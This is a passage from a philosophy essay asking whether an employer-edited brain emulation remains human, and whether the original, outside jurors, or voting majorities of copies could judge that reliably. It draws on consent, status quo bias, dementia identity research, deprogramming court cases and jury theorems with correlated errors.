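Philosophers disagree about what the patient was choosing. Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt more like himself when he was manic. Richter points out that this reading is speculative without the patient's own account. Walter Glannon sees a paradox in the patient's autonomous decision, because it took away his autonomy.

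Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert returned to the case years later in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017). They argue that a change in someone's values or self-image isn't wrong in itself, since divorce and bereavement cause such changes too. They think it matters more whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating. The edited Mara would call hers liberating. But unlike the man's doctors, Mara's employer was adjusting the edit until she said she was pleased with it.

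### Who says yes to being copied

An owner who needs the original's permission can look for originals who will give it. A firm might offer 10,000 people a fee for a brain scan and the right to make edit C on their copies. If 9,900 refuse, the firm can scan the other hundred and copy them as often as it likes. Every emulation it runs would then come from someone who approved, so an inspector who interviewed the originals would find unanimous support for an edit that 99% of the people asked had rejected.

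Some of the hundred may admire devotion and want more of it. Others may not care what happens to a copy. A biological volunteer collects the fee and goes home, while someone else, the edited copy, wakes up wanting to do the firm's books. The less the volunteer thinks of that person as herself, the easier it is for her to consent. Pettigrew allows people to give less weight to future selves they don't recognize as themselves, which may be reasonable when someone is planning her own retirement. But a firm that recruits volunteers will end up with the people who give such selves the least weight.

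It would help to ask each volunteer whether she would accept the edit herself. Nobody can yet offer this to a biological person, but an emulation could take the edit with no unedited copy left behind. If she agrees to that, she has accepted the change for herself, but if she agrees only when the edit goes to a copy, she is giving permission to alter somebody else.

### Attachment to the way things are

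Originals may instead say no too readily, because people tend to prefer whatever they already have. In a 1989 experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to trade each student's item for the other. About nine in ten of each group kept what they had, although students who could choose either item split almost evenly. The unedited Mara may likewise value her boredom partly because she already has it.

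In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test*, a check for status quo bias. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some trait, the test is to ask her whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she rejects both changes, she should explain why the present amount happens to be about the best one. If she can't, there is reason to suspect she has this bias.

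Mara objects to being less easily bored, so we ask whether she would like to be more easily bored. She surely wouldn't. She might answer that boredom helps her notice when she is wasting her time, but that too much of it would stop her finishing anything. Those are reasons to want some boredom and not too much, but they don't show that her current level is right.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a *double reversal test*, which can be adapted to her case. Suppose a software fault makes the emulation much more easily bored, and the firm offsets it with a permanent patch that brings her back to normal. A year later the fault disappears but the patch remains, so she is less easily bored than she has ever been. If she doesn't want her old level of boredom back, her objection to a mild version of edit A probably came from attachment to what she had. But edit A removes boredom altogether, and she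 could consistently welcome the mild version and refuse the full one.

The test does less to undermine her objection to edit C. She would refuse to put her employer first, and she might also refuse to become indifferent to everyone she works for. But she can explain why something in between is better, since she wants to be decent to her employer and still have a life of her own.

The test also doesn't discredit a verdict that the edited Mara isn't human. Bostrom and Ord were asking whether a change would make things better or worse overall. Someone who believes that human minds fall within a certain range will expect a large change in either direction to put a mind outside it, just as an atom much heavier or much lighter than gold isn't gold. The original Mara might be biased about whether her boredom is worth keeping and still be right that a mind without it is no longer human.

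### Twenty small steps

In a 2012 essay, the writer Scott Alexander described a different way around the original's refusal. Gandhi would never take a pill that made him want to murder people. But he accepts a million dollars to take one that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder, because he would still be extremely peaceful and could give the money to charity. The slightly less peaceful Gandhi then gets the same offer. If each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5% more murderous than he is now, but no more, repeated offers eventually produce one who kills people.

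The firm could introduce edit C in the same way. Put the unedited Mara at 100 on a scale of independence, and put a mind that wants above all to serve the firm at 0. Say that she gains 10 units of benefit, perhaps as extra running time, for each point she gives up. The loss, as she sees it, is the square of the number of points between the mind she has now and the mind she would become. Small changes hardly trouble her, and large ones horrify her. (The numbers are invented, but they reproduce Alexander's rule.)

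| Independence after the edits | Total payment | Loss as the first Mara sees it | Net value to the first Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50 | 25 | +25 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 85 | 150 | 225 | −75 |
| 50 | 500 | 2,500 | −2,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |

Mara's best choice is to give up five points and stop. But the Mara at 95 makes the next decision, and she measures the loss from 95, so giving up another five points looks to her like a gain of 25, just as the first five did to her predecessor. After twenty such bargains the firm has its willing servant. Every Mara who agreed to a step came out ahead by her own reckoning, even though the first Mara would have refused the second step.

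A rule requiring each edit to be approved by the mind just before it would permit the whole chain of edits. To prevent this, the rule has to refer to the mind before the first edit. Alexander's Gandhi can only protect himself in advance, for instance by giving a friend his most treasured possessions, with instructions to destroy them if he goes below 95%. He needs the friend because the original Gandhi won't be around to object, whereas Mara's original can be around if someone keeps her file.

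The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit advised people to approach life-changing decisions gradually and leave themselves a way back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. This is good advice if the person who reaches the halfway point would still turn back when she should, but each step in Mara's chain makes her less likely to do so.

Giving the first self a permanent veto would cause its own problems. Few ten-year-olds would approve of the adults they become, but we don't think they should stay children for that reason. Limiting the veto to edits avoids the worst of this, because Mara could still change through experience. But after thirty years of running, she might want to edit away an old grudge that her first self still enjoyed, and it would be odd to let her first self stop her. A court could instead let the original pause the edits if she objected to the total change,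 until someone independent of the firm had examined them.

### Questioning the original

Margo's doctors have only her signature, and the man with the stimulator could never hear his two selves disagree. The unedited Mara, however, can read the firm's proposal, ask what a clause means and say that her instructions never covered a case like this. Because the firm could ask her what she meant, it could avoid some of the guesswork in the dementia cases, where the Dutch doctor had to interpret a document.

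The original Mara can also help identify what the edits changed. The edited Mara's memories of her afternoons spent on invoices may mislead her, but the original can say what those afternoons were like. She can suggest questions that no engineer would think of, such as whether the edited Mara still hums while she reconciles accounts, or still rereads her sister's letters. If the edited Mara has stopped without noticing, the two of them have found a change that neither could have found alone. The original is less useful for judging what the edited life feels like, and a judge who had lived both ways might do better.

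The unedited Mara's evidence is reliable only if whoever keeps her file can be trusted. The firm could edit her as well, or show her a flattering account of the edited Mara's day. An independent archive could store the copy and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The archive would also have to decide whether to keep her running or paused. If she runs for ten years, experience will change her, and she will no longer be the mind as it was before the edits. If the archive keeps her paused and wakes a fresh copy for each hearing, every copy will start from the same memories, but someone will have to choose what to tell her about the years she has missed.

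A fresh copy of the original Mara also creates a problem when the hearing ends, because she would mind if the court switched her off. The edited Mara would allow it without complaint.

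## Are biological humans better judges from outside?

A court that didn't want to wake the original could ask biological humans instead. Mara's sister, a neighbor or twelve strangers could read her answers, watch her work and say whether she is still human. The firm hasn't edited any of them, and although it can advertise to them, it can't delete the jurors who disagree and try again with fresh copies.

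Biological humans can also claim that the word "human" belongs to them. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns thinks most people would define humanity roughly as a dictionary does, as all living human beings. If emulations want to join, the existing members might expect a say, as citizens have a say in whom their country naturalizes. Even if that entitles them to judge, it doesn't show that they judge reliably. Their reliability is partly a question for psychologists, who have studied how people judge the sick, the reformed and the disliked, but have not studied how people judge emulations.

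### Taking the human side

In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published in a 2006 collection after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams defends humans' attachment to their own kind. He argues that human beings matter a great deal from a human point of view. He doesn't claim that they matter more than other creatures in the scheme of things, because the universe has no point of view from which to rank us high or low. When people are trapped in a burning building, their being human is reason enough for us to send help, and we don't ask how clever they are.

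Critics such as Peter Singer call favoring humans because they are human *speciesism* and compare it to racism. Racists also favor "one of us," and "because he's white" is no reason to give a man a job. Williams replies that racists seldom gave race alone as their reason. Once they had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that Black people were less intelligent or less moral, which helped keep the system going. People who favor humans don't use false justifications of this kind. They could mention language or culture, but those aren't why they would rescue someone from a fire. Williams admits that favoring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

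*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against Julian Savulescu, who thinks Williams underrates how much favoring humans resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Lucius Caviola treats the link between speciesism and other prejudices as partly an empirical matter, and in 2019 he and two colleagues reported that people who score high on a measure of speciesism also tend to score higher on racism and sexism. That doesn't show that the attitudes are equally wrong. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a College of Charleston teaching outline, raises a simpler difficulty. If favoring humans is a kind of group loyalty, Williams still has to say which group loyalties are acceptable.

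Williams was writing mainly about animals, and one of his remarks weakens the argument when we apply it to Mara. He says humans will always act as trustees for other animals, because those animals can't ask for a justification or understand one. Oppressed human groups are different, because they come of age when they speak for themselves. Mara can speak for herself. If the jurors told her she wasn't one of them, she could ask why. If they answered that she has no body, or that she loves her employer too much, she could ask whether that was their real reason, just as people did when racists began to give reasons.

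In 1879 the Ponca chief Standing Bear asked a federal court in Nebraska to release him from army custody. The government's lawyer argued that an Indian was not a person under the law and so had no right to ask. Standing Bear addressed the court himself, and the judge, Elmer Dundy, ruled that he was a person. Only an outsider had the power to decide, and Dundy decided correctly, but he did so after hearing from Standing Bear.

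Williams ends his lecture by imagining fair-minded, well-informed visitors from space who conclude that things would go better without us. He thinks the only question left for a human at that point is which side to be on. This doesn't help with Mara, since she would say she is on the human side. In an abstract of the lecture, reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013), he says we should argue from what we care about and consider who might belong with "us." So even if he is right that humans are allowed to favor their own, the jurors still have to work out whether that includes Mara.

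### Families who see a stranger

Relatives of people with dementia are outsiders who remember what the person used to be like. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) used online support groups for three diseases to survey 248 relatives and friends of patients, about three-quarters of them spouses or partners. Frontotemporal dementia often damages honesty, empathy and concern for rules. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly weakens the muscles, so ALS patients were the comparison group.

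| Patient's disease | People surveyed | "Still the same person underneath" (1 to 5) | How deep the changes go (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 58 | 4.22 | 54.0 |
| Alzheimer's | 114 | 3.37 | 75.1 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 76 | 2.99 | 80.6 |

The three groups of patients had about equal trouble with daily life, so the differences don't simply reflect how ill they were. Strohminger and Nichols also asked how much each patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and on 15 others, such as curiosity and humor. They then estimated the effect of each kind of change while holding the rest constant. A patient who had changed morally by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) more than another was rated 0.73 standard deviations higher on lost identity. Language loss had a much smaller effect, 0.15. Memory loss and changes in the nonmoral traits had no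 measurable effect.

A jury that judged as these families did would probably pay little attention to edit A, because a tendency to get bored is more like curiosity than honesty. It would care more about edit C, which changed Mara's loyalties. It also might not object if the firm erased her childhood, provided she was still kind.

Each person in the study rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife who felt hurt or exhausted may have rated her husband lower on both. Strohminger and Nichols considered whether a failing relationship makes a patient seem like a stranger. Their data better fitted the reverse, that a relationship fails because the patient seems like a stranger, but a single survey can't show which came first. They also asked whether patients were still themselves, not whether they were still human. I doubt many wives would have said their husbands were no longer human.

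In 2018 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued that studies like this don't measure identity, even in the sense of being one and the same person. A wife who says "he's not the man I married" usually means that her husband is very different, not that he is literally someone else. Similarly, a juror who says that Mara "isn't human any more" might mean only that she has changed a lot.

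### Changes for the worse

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railroad foreman in Vermont. He had been hard-working and quiet, but after he recovered he seemed different to many people, Shoemaker and Tobia report in *Personal Identity*. His friends said he was "no longer Gage."

Kevin Tobia suspected that people accept this verdict partly because Gage changed for the worse. In an experiment he published in 2015, some participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel after the accident, and others read about a cruel Phineas who became kind. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether they sided with a man who thought Phineas was still the same person or with one who thought he wasn't. Those who had read about the change for the worse leaned further toward the view that he wasn't the same person, although the change was just as large in both stories.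 In a follow-up paper, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia reports that the direction of a change also affects people's judgments about medical ethics.

Tobia thinks the same effect may explain the appeal of a Derek Parfit story he discusses in LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity*. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit great estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He asks his wife to hold him to this even if he later changes his mind, because he thinks the older man won't really be him. Many readers find this plausible, perhaps because they think he would be changing for the worse. Tobia wrote a reversed version in which the young man opposes socialism, and which version a reader sees as a decline depends on the reader's politics.

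If being human is a matter of how a mind works, jurors are wrong to let their verdict depend on whether a change seems good or bad. A mind can become too gentle to be human, as well as too cruel. If "human" is partly a word of praise, whether the change seems good is relevant, but then the verdict will depend on what each juror admires.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found an effect of this kind in three studies published in 2014. They described a person's behavior to participants and asked whether it came from the person's *true self*, meaning who the person is deep down. Participants were more likely to say yes if they thought the behavior was good. Where liberals and conservatives disagreed about what was good, each side tended to say that the behavior it approved of came from the true self. Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found the same belief that the true self is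 good in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among Americans with a low opinion of humanity.

A firm could exploit this to sway jurors whose own minds were unedited. If it made Mara gentle, honest and generous as well as obedient, many of them would probably conclude that the real Mara had finally emerged.

Mara's endorsement might influence outsiders too. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Jennifer Rowe asks whether people would be more willing to call the new Gage the same man if he consciously embraced his new character. If they would, an edit that makes Mara approve of herself will also make outsiders more likely to approve of her. A court that wants an independent opinion should therefore not tell the jurors about her endorsement until they have answered.

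Outsiders can also form an opinion too early and never revise it. Writers repeated "no longer Gage" for more than a century. According to University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation*, newer discoveries require changes to the usual account of the rest of Gage's life. He spent years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which is hard to reconcile with the legend that he was a drifter.

### Who looks less evolved

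In research published in 2015, Nour Kteily and colleagues asked people directly how human other groups are. Participants rated each group from 0 to 100 by placing it along the familiar drawing in which an ape-like creature turns step by step into an upright modern man. In one study, about 200 Americans placed Muslims roughly 14 points below Americans. Across seven studies in three countries, people who gave a group low ratings were also more hostile to it in other ways, such as supporting torture, and ordinary prejudice didn't fully explain this. Low ratings became more common just after the Boston Marathon bombing and the murder of a soldier in London, both in 2013.

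No group evolves or regresses in a week, so the shift must have come from the raters' anger or fear. Some psychologists doubt that answers like these express a belief that other people are less human. In 2021 Florence Enock and colleagues found that people attribute more of the good traits they associate with humans, such as generosity, to their own side, and more of the bad ones, such as jealousy, to political opponents, immigrants and criminals. That looks more like dislike than a denial of humanity.

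Who is right hardly matters to Mara's case. If jurors say "not human" because they dislike her kind, their verdict is no evidence about her mind. They could easily dislike her kind, since copies of her would be doing every local bookkeeper's job for a fraction of the wage.

### What people think of uploading

Many biological humans might reject Mara's claim because she is an emulation, regardless of what the firm had edited. In 2020 about 1,000 professional philosophers answered a survey question about someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation. About 54% accepted or leaned toward the view that the person dies, and just over 27% toward the view that the person survives. Only 23% of the invited philosophers completed the survey, so the figures may not represent the profession.

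More respondents favored a psychological account of personal identity (44%) than a biological one (19%). So presumably some philosophers think that a person goes wherever her mind goes but doubt that her mind would go into the computer. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* illustrates the choice with a patient who uploads his consciousness before his family buries his body. He is dead if we are living organisms, but if we are minds it's harder to say, because the procedure could leave several minds with an equal claim to be him. The paper suggests asking whether what mattered to the patient has continued, which may have a clearer answer. These answers concern whether he is the same person and leave open whether he is human.

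The general public's views are less well known. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) calls the public a key stakeholder that researchers have understudied. Most existing surveys ask whether people approve of the technology. In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues reported that people more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more, while people familiar with science fiction condemned it less. In a later survey of 1,007 people, those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their own lives mattered were the least likely to approve.

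Whether people have souls would at least be relevant to whether Mara is human, unlike a juror's disgust or taste in novels. Jurors may also assume an emulation's life is worse than it is, as healthy people seem to do when they rate life on dialysis.

### Parents who wanted their children back

Outsiders who are sure that someone has lost herself may want to bring her back by force. In 1977 the parents of five Unification Church members asked a San Francisco court for custody of their adult children, aged 21 to 26, according to Christianity Today's *deprogramming cults fight back*. The parents wanted to hand them over to deprogrammers, who tried to talk converts out of their new beliefs and told them they couldn't leave until they had listened.

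In *Katz v. Superior Court* (Sims, 1977), the father of one of five converts said his daughter used to be curious and critical but had become childlike and artificially cheerful, and her voice was higher. He thought she had a mind of her own but that something controlled it, as if she were under hypnosis. A psychiatrist who had interviewed each convert for a little over an hour reported poor memories, blunted emotions and fixed smiles, but admitted the daughter had no standard mental illness. Experts on the other side tested the converts, found nothing wrong with them, and said the parents' experts were describing ordinary religious devotion. All five testified that they wanted to go on living as they had chosen.

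The trial judge gave the parents temporary custody and said that their love for their children had influenced him. The appeal court reversed his decision for the two converts who were still contesting it. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the experts, and it didn't find that the converts were right about themselves. But the parents had relied on a law that covered anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons," and the court held that this wording was too vague to apply to beliefs, since everyone meets advertisers and salesmen. A court would also have to judge the faith itself to decide whether faith or manipulation had changed the converts.

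The appeal court therefore set a much stricter standard. The state could treat adults against their will only if they were "gravely disabled," which in California meant unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. Even then, it had to give them the same legal protections as people being committed to a mental hospital. Sims wrote that requiring less would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control."

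By that standard, Mara's sister could not have the edits reversed against Mara's will merely because Mara had become a stranger to her. Mara can do a skilled job, and if the firm paid her she could presumably rent her own hardware. The sister's case is stronger than the parents' in one respect, because the firm has a record of each edit and nobody has to infer from a fixed smile that someone interfered with Mara. A court could establish what had happened to Mara without judging her beliefs, but it would still need a reason to alter her again without her consent.

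Three of the five converts changed sides and accepted their parents' custody before the appeal court ruled. This doesn't prove the parents right, because the lawyers who had represented one of them told the court they couldn't tell whether she had changed sides freely. She was in the custody of people who wanted her to recant. Mara is in a similar position, since the firm that controls her wants her to be grateful.

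Courts can also act against whoever did the persuading and leave the convert alone. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn*, Mosk (1988) allowed two former members to take the Unification Church to trial over claims that recruiters had hidden who they were. He held that the case concerned the deception, not the truth of the church's beliefs. A court could likewise punish the firm for editing Mara without giving anyone else control of her.

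### Jurors who stand to gain

The parents in *Katz* also complained that their children's money was going to church leaders. Sims saw parental devotion in what they did, and there is no reason to think they were after the money. But biological humans would have much to gain from a verdict that edited emulations aren't human. If the law protects only humans, whoever owns the hardware can keep everything the emulations earn. An emulation who isn't human might have no vote and no claim to the savings she remembers putting aside. In Hanson's em economy, biological humans live mostly on their investments, so almost any biological juror would profit from the verdict.

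Williams's point about racists' reasons would then apply to the jurors. A man whose pension depends on unpaid emulations might sincerely believe that they have lost their humanity. We would have to ask whether he would still believe it if his pension came from somewhere else.

Some people would gain from the opposite verdict, that emulations are human. Someone who hopes to live on as an emulation would, and so would a bookkeeper who lost her job to the emulation Mara. If Mara is human, the firm may have to pay Mara properly, and she would no longer be so cheap to employ.

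Courts usually exclude a judge who has money at stake, but they can't do that when every available judge does. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over their own pay, and every judge who could hear the case had an interest in it. The Supreme Court decided it anyway under an old rule that lets interested judges sit when there are no others. Emulations would have an interest in Mara's case too, so a court might need the same rule for its jurors.

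The court could still consider each juror's interests when it weighs the verdict. If jurors who would profit from a verdict of "not human" find that Mara is human, their finding is strong evidence, for the same reason that a complaint from her would be. If they find that she isn't human, the court should want the same finding from people who would lose money by it.

### Getting a better verdict from them

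Outsiders avoid the mistake that makes Mara's endorsement so weak. The firm can't install their answer, and they still have the feelings that the edits removed, so they can notice that those feelings are missing. But they tend to equate being human with what they admire, and they may let dislike, disgust or their own interests decide.

A court can reduce some of these mistakes by choosing a varied jury. A hundred copies of the edited Mara would probably all make the same error about her. Jurors with different politics and jobs will often make different errors, and comparing their answers would help expose those errors, but adding more jurors won't help with an error they all share.

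The jurors don't need to know whose mind they are judging, so the court could also give them long written interviews with the edited Mara, the unedited copy and several biological bookkeepers, without saying which was which, and ask them to pick out any mind that didn't seem human. If they didn't know Mara was software, that fact would be less likely to disgust them.

In a second round, similar to the reversal test, the court could tell half the jurors that the edited Mara came first and that the firm had edited her into the other one. If jurors picked the same Mara whichever order they heard, they would be responding to something about her. If they always picked the one they believed came second, they would only be objecting to change. Neither round would remove the jurors' financial interests, so the court should at least keep the firm's shareholders off the jury.

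## Can a majority of emulations decide?

In Hanson's em economy, biological humans would soon be a small minority living on their investments. Emulations could reasonably ask why that minority should decide what emulations are. If emulations are people, a democracy that excludes them leaves out most of its population, and anyone who defends it owes them a reason.

Bradley and Saad count the loss of a political voice among the wrongs done to Emma, a fictional emulation whose makers trained her until she approved of their values. Emma's mind resembles an ordinary adult's, so she presumably has the same interest in how she is governed. But she can't vote, own property or sign a contract. The company doesn't even let her form political views, because it doesn't want to annoy customers.

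Excluding Mara merely for being software would be hard to justify. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came to exist. A state might still favor members of its own community, as when it spends more on citizens than on foreigners, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could belong to the community too. If Mara does the books for half the shops in a town, its residents have closer ties to her than to strangers on the other side of the world.

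A majority is entitled to decide how a statute uses the word "human", since somebody has to write the statute. But voting that Mara's mind works as human minds do doesn't make it so. The vote is evidence of how Mara's mind works only if majorities tend to be right about such questions.

### Voters made to order

A political party that wants more votes usually has to persuade people, because it can't create new voters quickly. If voters can be copied, a vote count no longer measures how many people found an argument convincing. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg asks how to allocate votes when copying is easy and people can do "ballot box stuffing" with copies of themselves.

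Online voting already has a similar problem, because one person can open a thousand accounts. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) proposes to admit only real, natural persons and give each one vote. That works against fake voters, but it would also exclude every copy of Mara, edited or not, even though each would be a separate mind with a stake in the result.

In 2015, the law professor Ryan Calo called this difficulty the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He imagines a conscious machine that has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right. The machine claims a right to copy itself, and its copies then ask for the vote. Granting both requests would overwhelm the political system, so Calo asks which right we should take away. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) describe the same choice in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*.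 They write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds.

The machine in Calo's story copies itself, but Mara's employer decides how many copies of her exist. Each of Hanson's 1,000 leading lineages might have billions or trillions of members, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book.

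Suppose there are 1,000 lineages. Of these, 999 are unedited and have 1,000 copies each, which makes 999,000 voters. The last lineage is Mara's. The firm found that edits A, B and C made her an excellent bookkeeper, so it runs 9 million edited copies of her. They cast 90% of the votes, so if 56% of them vote the same way, they form a majority of all voters.

If the emulations voted that edited emulations are still human, the result would depend mostly on which mind employers had chosen to copy. If the firm lost a large contract the next year and deleted eight and a half million copies of Mara, the 999,000 unedited voters would have a two-thirds majority, and the verdict might be reversed without any voter changing her view.

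Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, and suggests weighting votes by how fast each em runs. With equal votes, a lineage could run a thousand very slow voters for about the price of one at normal speed, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. Weighting by speed prevents this, although he notes that it would require intrusive monitoring. But it also makes votes proportional to hardware, and the firm pays for Mara's hardware.

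### What nine million opinions are worth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed how a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter has a 60% chance of picking the right one. If the voters are independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 98%, and it becomes almost certain to be right with enough voters.

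Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, say that results like the *Condorcet jury theorem* form the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, which defend majority rule on the grounds that majorities tend to be right. The theorem assumes that there is a right answer, which may not be true if people are still working out what "human" should mean. It also assumes that voters do better than chance. If each of 101 voters has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

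Copies of one woman don't meet the independence requirement, because when one of them gets a question wrong, the rest usually will too. The size of the problem depends on *r*, the average correlation between voters' errors. This correlation is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones.

Correlation makes a group's results less steady. If *n* independent voters each have a probability *p* of being right, the share who get a question right varies from one question to the next with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When their errors are correlated, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, which *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces to work on voting by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent voters whose results would be equally steady:

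effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For r = 0.9, 9 million Maras count as 9,000,000 divided by about 8,100,000, or 1.1 voters. The 8,999,999 Maras after the first therefore add about a tenth of a voter between them. More copies wouldn't help, because the result can never exceed 1/r, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

The 999 other lineages have only a tenth of the votes but far more information. If the copies in each lineage are as alike as Mara's, each lineage is worth about 1.1 independent voters. Together, the 999 are worth about 1,110 if errors in different lineages are unrelated. If those errors have a correlation of 0.1, the total falls to about ten, which is still nine times what the winning side has.

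The 0.9 figure is a guess. The owners in Shulman's scenario would keep the correlation high by deleting copies before their values drift. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that copies doing different jobs may develop different values, and that finding and removing the differences could be expensive. But even if *r* were only 0.3, the 9 million Maras would count as about 3.3 voters.

An experiment with AI models shows how correlated errors can be even among judges who aren't copies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, while the best single model was right on 71.8%.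 Kohli estimated that a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unlike the seven model families, the 9 million Maras all have the same maker, which wants them to give the same answer.

The number of effective voters measures how steady a majority is, not whether it is right. *Odds Law* shows that when voters share a cause of error, the chance of a wrong majority levels off as the group grows, instead of falling to zero. It levels off at the chance that the shared cause makes most of them wrong. Edit C is such a cause. If it makes each Mara 95% likely to say she is still human whether or not she is, then 9 million Maras will be wrong when they are no longer human.

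The unedited lineages share causes of error too. They may all have read the firm's account of what edit C does, and if that account is misleading, it will mislead many of them in the same direction. Courtroom jurors are arguably always in this position, according to Dietrich and List in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, because they all base their votes on the same evidence. Adding jurors can't overcome evidence that points the wrong way. Keeping voters ignorant of one another's evidence would make them more independent but less likely to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this tension in an earlier paper, also called *Jury Theorems* (2016). Lineages that had each questioned edited Maras, and asked different things, would give better evidence than lineages that had all read the same summary.

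### Who votes on who may vote

Information isn't the only reason to give people votes. Most voters know little about tax policy, but they are still entitled to a say in it. So the 9 million Maras might accept that together they carry only as much information as one woman and still insist on 9 million votes, because the law applies to each of them.

Someone must decide whether emulations may vote before their votes can be counted. The political theorist Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy can't settle by its own methods who is part of the people. A vote on membership needs a list of voters, and a vote on that list would need another list. This difficulty is known as the *boundary problem*, and Robert Goodin's 2007 treatment of it has been much discussed.

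Choosing who may vote is especially awkward when the issue is whether someone is human. Suppose only humans may vote, and the vote is on whether edited emulations are human. If the edited Maras take part, they can win by nine to one and confirm that they were entitled to vote. If they are excluded, the unedited voters can decide that edited emulations aren't human and confirm that the exclusion was right. Since each electorate can approve its own membership, neither result justifies the choice of electorate.

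Whelan's conclusion may be too pessimistic. Arrhenius argues in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that the democratic tradition has the resources to solve the problem. Valentini identifies three main proposals in *Who Should Decide*. The first gives a say to everyone a decision affects, the second to everyone subject to it, and the third to people with national, social or cultural ties to one another.

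The first two proposals would let the edited Mara vote without anyone first deciding whether she is human. The verdict affects her more than almost anyone, since it may determine whether the firm can delete her, and she will have to live under any law that follows from it. She must still have interests to qualify, but a mind can have interests without being human. The proposal based on shared ties is less useful because it depends on whether she is still one of us, which is close to the question being voted on.

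Goodin favored the principle of affected interests. Who is affected depends on what gets decided, so he thought it safest to include anyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean nearly everybody. In Mara's case that includes biological humans, such as her sister, and copies that don't exist yet, since a verdict of "not human" might lead the firm to make 10 million more of her. None of these principles stops the firm from increasing the number of affected people by copying them.

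### Changing how copies count

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing changes to the voting rules by asking whether we would accept them for ourselves. If biological humans could duplicate themselves at will, we would probably amend our constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible amendment would require the creator of a copy to share a single vote with it.

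The table shows how this rule and two others apply to the invented electorate, assuming that every edited Mara votes "still human" and every unedited emulation, including the saved Mara from before the edits, votes "no longer human".

| Rule | "Still human" | "No longer human" | One edited copy's vote, compared with one unedited copy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 9,000,000 | 999,000 | Equal |
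| One vote per lineage | 1 | 999 | 1/9,000 |
| Each lineage votes as it was before editing | 0 | 1,000 | Nothing |
| Separate majorities | Wins among the edited | Wins among the unedited | About 1/9 |

**One vote per lineage** removes the reward for copying. It also better reflects how much information a lineage provides, which is little more than one voter's worth. But each Mara would have a nine-millionth of a vote because of her employer's decision. Commenters on *Ideas wanted*, a request for suggestions from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed similar schemes. One warned that if someone made a hundred copies, each might get a hundredth of a vote and a hundredth of a guaranteed income, which may be too little to survive on. If we must divide votes, this is a reason not to divide what people live on as well.

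The rule is also unfair to copies who have diverged. After thirty years, two unedited Maras might have different jobs and spouses and opposite politics, yet they would share one vote, while identical twins get one each. Another commenter suggested giving new copies a vote after a waiting period, once they had diverged, much as children wait eighteen years. Others objected that copies could be designed not to diverge. Most of Hanson's ems wouldn't qualify, because they exist only for a short task.

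The rule also doesn't protect anyone within a lineage. If a thousand unedited Maras were still running, the edited ones would outvote them and cast the lineage's vote. The firm could also win a majority by editing minds from more lineages instead of making more copies of one. It would need to edit only 501 of the thousand lineages, with one copy of each.

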